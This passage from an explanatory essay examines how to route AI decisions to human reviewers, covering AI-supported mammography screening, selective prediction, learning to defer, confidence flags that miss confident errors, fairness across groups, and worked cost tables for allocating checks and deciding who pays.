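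The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 65 might have appeared after the two years. Others may be overdiagnoses, which raise the share of cancers found at screening without helping anyone. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless.

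The trial also tested the risk score and the marks together, so it can't show which of them helped radiologists find the extra cancers. It does show that one radiologist, instead of two, could read about 93% of images without measurable harm, as long as that radiologist had the AI's help.

Lång and colleagues' interim figures show why so few images needed a second reader:

| AI score | Images | Cancers found | Images per cancer |
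|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the score identifies images with cancer, because radiologists read the images with a score of 10 most thoroughly and may have missed more cancers among the rest.

### When a model hands over a case

A model can also decide some cases and pass on those where its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which equals its error rate if every error counts the same. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective risk.

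*Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a system for spotting peer reviews written by AI, where a false accusation could be serious. The system's confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of cases, 94.7% of them correctly, and left the other 21% for a person to read.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Dutch researchers tried the same idea on old mammograms. The AI would have decided the 38% of cases where its certainty was high, and two radiologists would have read the rest. Cancer detection and call-back rates would have stayed almost the same, and the AI would have cleared only one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found. But the study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the AI's decisions.

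MASAI sorts images by the chance of cancer, while the Dutch scheme sorts them by the uncertainty of the AI's prediction. If the AI predicts cancer with high certainty, two radiologists read the image in MASAI, but the Dutch scheme calls the woman back without any radiologist looking at it.

An AI's uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a human reviewer would do better. Learning to defer trains a system to consider the reviewer's likely accuracy too. In the standard set-up, which *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes, the system compares the expected loss from its own answer with the expected loss from an expert's answer plus a consultation fee. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 and a check costs $20. The AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two cases, while a reviewer has a 5% chance of being wrong about one and a 30% chance of being wrong about the other.

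| | AI decides | Reviewer decides, including the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Case the reviewer is good at | $300 | $70 |
| Case that is hard for both | $300 | $320 |

If the AI is equally unsure about two cases and the reviewer is good at only one, only that one is worth handing over. To learn which cases a reviewer is good at, the system needs examples of how reviewers perform. Standard training collects every expert's answer on every training case, which can be prohibitively expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods that consult only some of the experts.

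*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poor second opinion can introduce more errors than it corrects. The study used AI models to judge whether news articles were positive or negative about a person or organisation. Across four datasets, the error rate in the least confident 10% of answers was 2.1 to 4.4 times the overall rate. In one dataset, 90 of the 216 answers in that group were wrong. A second model corrected 24 of these errors but changed 59 right answers to wrong ones. A bad enough human checker would also do net harm, even when more than 40% of the answers being checked are wrong.

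Deferral also wastes information if the system must choose between the AI's answer and the person's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four possible answers, where the right one depends on two facts. The AI has one, such as a patient's vital signs, and the doctor has the other, such as what the patient said about past illnesses. If all four answers are equally likely, the AI and the doctor are each right half the time, and so is a system that picks one of them to decide. Someone with both facts would always be right. A reviewer should therefore see the evidence behind the AI's answer as well as whatever the AI lacks.

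### Errors that never get a flag

A confidence threshold can't catch an error if the AI is sure of its answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are when AI systems judge which of two answers is better. JEV, a cheap system that gives a verdict and probabilities but no explanation, was at least 90% confident in 12% of its errors in one test and 21% in another. The shares were 25% and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 68% and 53% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 90% threshold would have missed more than half of Gemini's errors.

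How well a flag works also depends on the task. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborately written, and 1.5% of the time when the better answer was. In another test, the systems had to judge whether general answers contained made-up information, with nothing to check them against. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, but its average confidence was 91%.

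A flag that works for one system may not work for another. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that JEV's confidence was useful for choosing which moderation decisions to review, but that the confidence of a similar system, Laya, was much less reliable.

Mammography has a similar problem. In retrospective studies cited by Lång and colleagues, the AI version used in MASAI gave a risk score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers radiologists detected at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 40% of 305 interval cancers had the highest score and 23 had the lowest. A rule like MASAI's would have given those 23 women only one reader, who would also have seen a reassuringly low score.

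A newer version of an AI system doesn't necessarily flag more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one system. The newer version gave its highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). But not every interval cancer is a mistake. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, so even a perfect system might miss many of the rest.

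A record of past results can make a flag more reliable. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a model look up 50 similar past cases in which it stated a similar confidence. If it was 90% confident in those cases but right in only 60% of them, it can lower its estimate. On agent tasks, such as operating apps, leaving out the least confident 10% of attempts raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points.

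This depends on someone having graded the past cases. A deployer that grades only flagged cases won't discover the errors its AI made confidently, so it also needs to grade some unflagged ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it needn't grade many. They studied thresholds for passing verdicts to a stronger AI, with the aim of losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using the stronger AI for every case. With about 100 graded local cases and a cautious rule, the chance of a larger loss fell from about 45% to 5%.

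### Whether flags work equally well for everyone

An AI trained on few cases from a group may be less confident about that group's cases. More of them then go to a human, which may help the group if the reviewer is good. But the AI can still be less accurate on the group's cases that it decides itself. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that selective prediction, where the AI decides only the cases it is confident about, can widen gaps in accuracy between groups and even lower accuracy for groups that already had the worst results.

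Some of the evidence is more positive. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how school pupils will do on maths questions and hand over about a fifth of cases. The share handed over was 19–22% whatever the pupil's gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. But similar hand-over rates don't prove equal treatment. Handing over 20% of girls' cases and 20% of boys' cases could still catch most of the errors about boys and few of those about girls.

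In MASAI, AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers across age groups and levels of breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, the share rose from 60% to 71.1% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). But the trial didn't record ethnicity, so it can't show whether the score worked equally well for women with an immigrant background, who were up to 35% of the women it aimed to include. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually compare only broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones.

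Institutions can also misuse a flag. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that they may cite uncertainty to justify withholding decisions about people they would rather not serve. Sending a case to a human helps only if the review is prompt. If a lender's reviewer takes six weeks, the applicant may give up.

### Ten thousand judgments, checked in different ways

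In our earlier example, 500 of 10,000 judgments are wrong. Checks fix 80% of the wrong judgments they reach and spoil 2% of the right ones. Each check costs $20.

| Who gets a check | Checks | Errors reached | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers at the end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 1,750 | 88 | 70 | 33 | 463 | $35,000 |
| Buyers who can't sense errors | 1,750 | 88 | 70 | 33 | 463 | $35,000 |
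| Buyers who partly sense errors | 1,750 | 250 | 200 | 30 | 330 | $35,000 |
| Cases with a good risk flag | 1,750 | 300 | 240 | 29 | 289 | $35,000 |
| Cases with a weaker flag | 1,750 | 200 | 160 | 31 | 371 | $35,000 |
| Cases with a poor flag | 1,750 | 100 | 80 | 33 | 453 | $35,000 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 190 | 290 | $200,000 |

Checks assigned by the good flag correct more than three times as many errors as random checks at the same cost. If k is the number of errors among the flagged cases, the net benefit is 0.82k − 35, so each error the flag misses reduces the net benefit by about 0.8 corrections. If the flag catches fewer than 250 errors, it does worse than charging a fee when buyers can partly sense that the AI is wrong. A fee can therefore improve accuracy more than a mediocre flag, though it doesn't distribute the benefits better.

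The good flag covers 17.5% of cases, and 17% of those are wrong, which is 3.4 times the overall rate. That ratio is within the range of 2.1 to 4.4 that Chatterjee and colleagues found, although they looked at the least confident 10% of cases. A flag this good is plausible, but a deployer shouldn't assume it without testing.

The flag may work better for some people than for others. Suppose better-off and poorer people have 250 errors each, and the flag reaches 200 of the first group's errors and 100 of the second's. Checks leave 90 of the original errors among better-off people and 170 among poorer people. When people bought checks without being able to sense errors, 190 and 240 remained. Both groups have fewer errors left with the flag, but the gap between them grows from 50 to 80.

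Checking everyone leaves almost exactly as many wrong answers as checking only the cases picked by the good flag, at nearly six times the cost. The extra 8,250 checks fix 160 errors but turn about 161 right answers wrong, because the error rate among unflagged cases is just below 2.4%, the rate at which checks fix as many answers as they spoil. Spending the extra $165,000 makes sense only if a missed error does more harm than a spoiled right answer.

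*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German study in which two radiologists still read every image, including those an AI had tagged as normal. Among 154,891 such images in the AI group, they called back 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Each reading of a normal-tagged image took 39 seconds on average, so two readers would spend roughly 168 hours for each cancer found, with about 95 call-backs. If the AI had cleared all these women by itself, cancer detection would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6%, and there would have been 15% fewer call-backs than in the control group.

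Those 20 cancers may also be fewer than careful readers could find. When neither radiologist could see the AI's tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 images the AI had classed as normal, a rate almost twice as high. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed. But we would expect this result if readers relax when they see the word "normal". A company that checks everyone while showing reviewers the AI's verdict may get less from the extra checks than the table suggests.

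The table counts every error as equally serious. When stakes differ, a deployer should rank cases by the chance of error multiplied by the loss. A 3% chance of a $5,000 mistake is worth more attention than a 10% chance of a $200 one. Texas's automatic rescoring, by contrast, selects essays by the stakes alone.

### Combining a flag, a sample and requests

A risk flag finds many errors cheaply but misses confident ones. Random checks find few errors, but they can reveal how many the flag misses. Subjects sometimes know facts that the system lacks, such as that an account holder was in hospital when someone else posted from the account. A deployer could use all of them and divide its 1,750 checks as follows:

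| Checks | Number | Errors reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the highest risk | 1,000 | 220 |
| Random sample of the other 9,000 | 400 | 12 |
| Free requests from subjects | 350 | 70 |
| Total | 1,750 | 302 |

This assumes that the flag's top 1,000 cases include 220 errors, that one request in five concerns a wrong judgment, and that no case is checked twice. The checks then fix 242 errors and turn 29 right answers into wrong ones, almost the same result as using the flag to assign all 1,750 checks. The deployer also learns that about 3.1% of the cases outside the top 1,000 are wrong, give or take 1.7 percentage points.

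The result depends on how well people choose what to contest. If only one request in 20 is about a wrong judgment, about 18 of the 350 requests involve errors, and the scheme fixes about 200 errors in total, 40 fewer than the flag alone. Its advantages would then be better information and a fairer hearing. Even if requests are free, they may come mostly from people with time and confidence, so it matters that the other 1,400 checks don't depend on anyone asking.

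MASAI included something close to free requests. Radiologists could call a woman back for a reported symptom, such as a lump, if they couldn't safely classify her mammogram as normal. In the interim results, symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 call-backs among women with risk scores of 1 to 9, but only 11 of 416 among those with a score of 10. What women reported mattered most when the AI's risk score was lower. Lång and colleagues don't report how many of the 114 had cancer.

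Deployers may get more requests for review than they can handle. As in Shavell's two-stage appeals, a brief first look could pick out those that deserve a full review. A cap on requests would be simpler, but it would favour whoever asks first.

### Who would pay

It makes sense for the deployer to pay for flagged checks, since it runs the AI and benefits from needing fewer reviewers. But it will check too little if most of the harm falls on others. A regulator could cap the error rate among unchecked cases instead of requiring a set number of checks, which would give the deployer a reason to improve how it flags cases.

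Enforcing such a limit requires a trustworthy random sample. The deployer should also pay for this, but because it would benefit from a low figure, an outside body should draw the cases and assign the reviewers, as in the Gujarat experiment. At $20 a check, 400 checks cost $8,000 plus administration. A small company might struggle to afford this, so companies using the same AI could share a sample if their cases are similar.

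The deployer could pay for each review that people request, as platforms do at Europe's dispute bodies, but this would give it a reason to make requests difficult. A fixed charge based on the expected number of requests would remove that reason but also weaken the deployer's incentive to avoid errors that people notice. When a public body such as a tax assessor uses the AI, taxpayers would pay for requested reviews along with the other checks.

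A flag also has costs beyond the reviewers' time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if call-backs rose from 3.2% to 5.5% after AI was introduced, the work of handling them would grow from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. That would more than cancel out the time saved by replacing one of two readers. MASAI avoided this problem because the number of women without cancer who were called back hardly changed. Whether it saved money overall also depends on the price of the AI, and Hernström and colleagues said an economic analysis was under way.

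A company will probably pass at least some of its costs on to customers. Spread over all 10,000 people in the example, 1,750 checks add $3.50 per person, while checking everyone adds $20. If people instead paid a fee for their own checks, 1,750 would pay $20 each and the rest nothing. The $3.50 matters more to a poorer customer than to a richer one, but whether a customer's case gets checked no longer depends on having $20 to spare.
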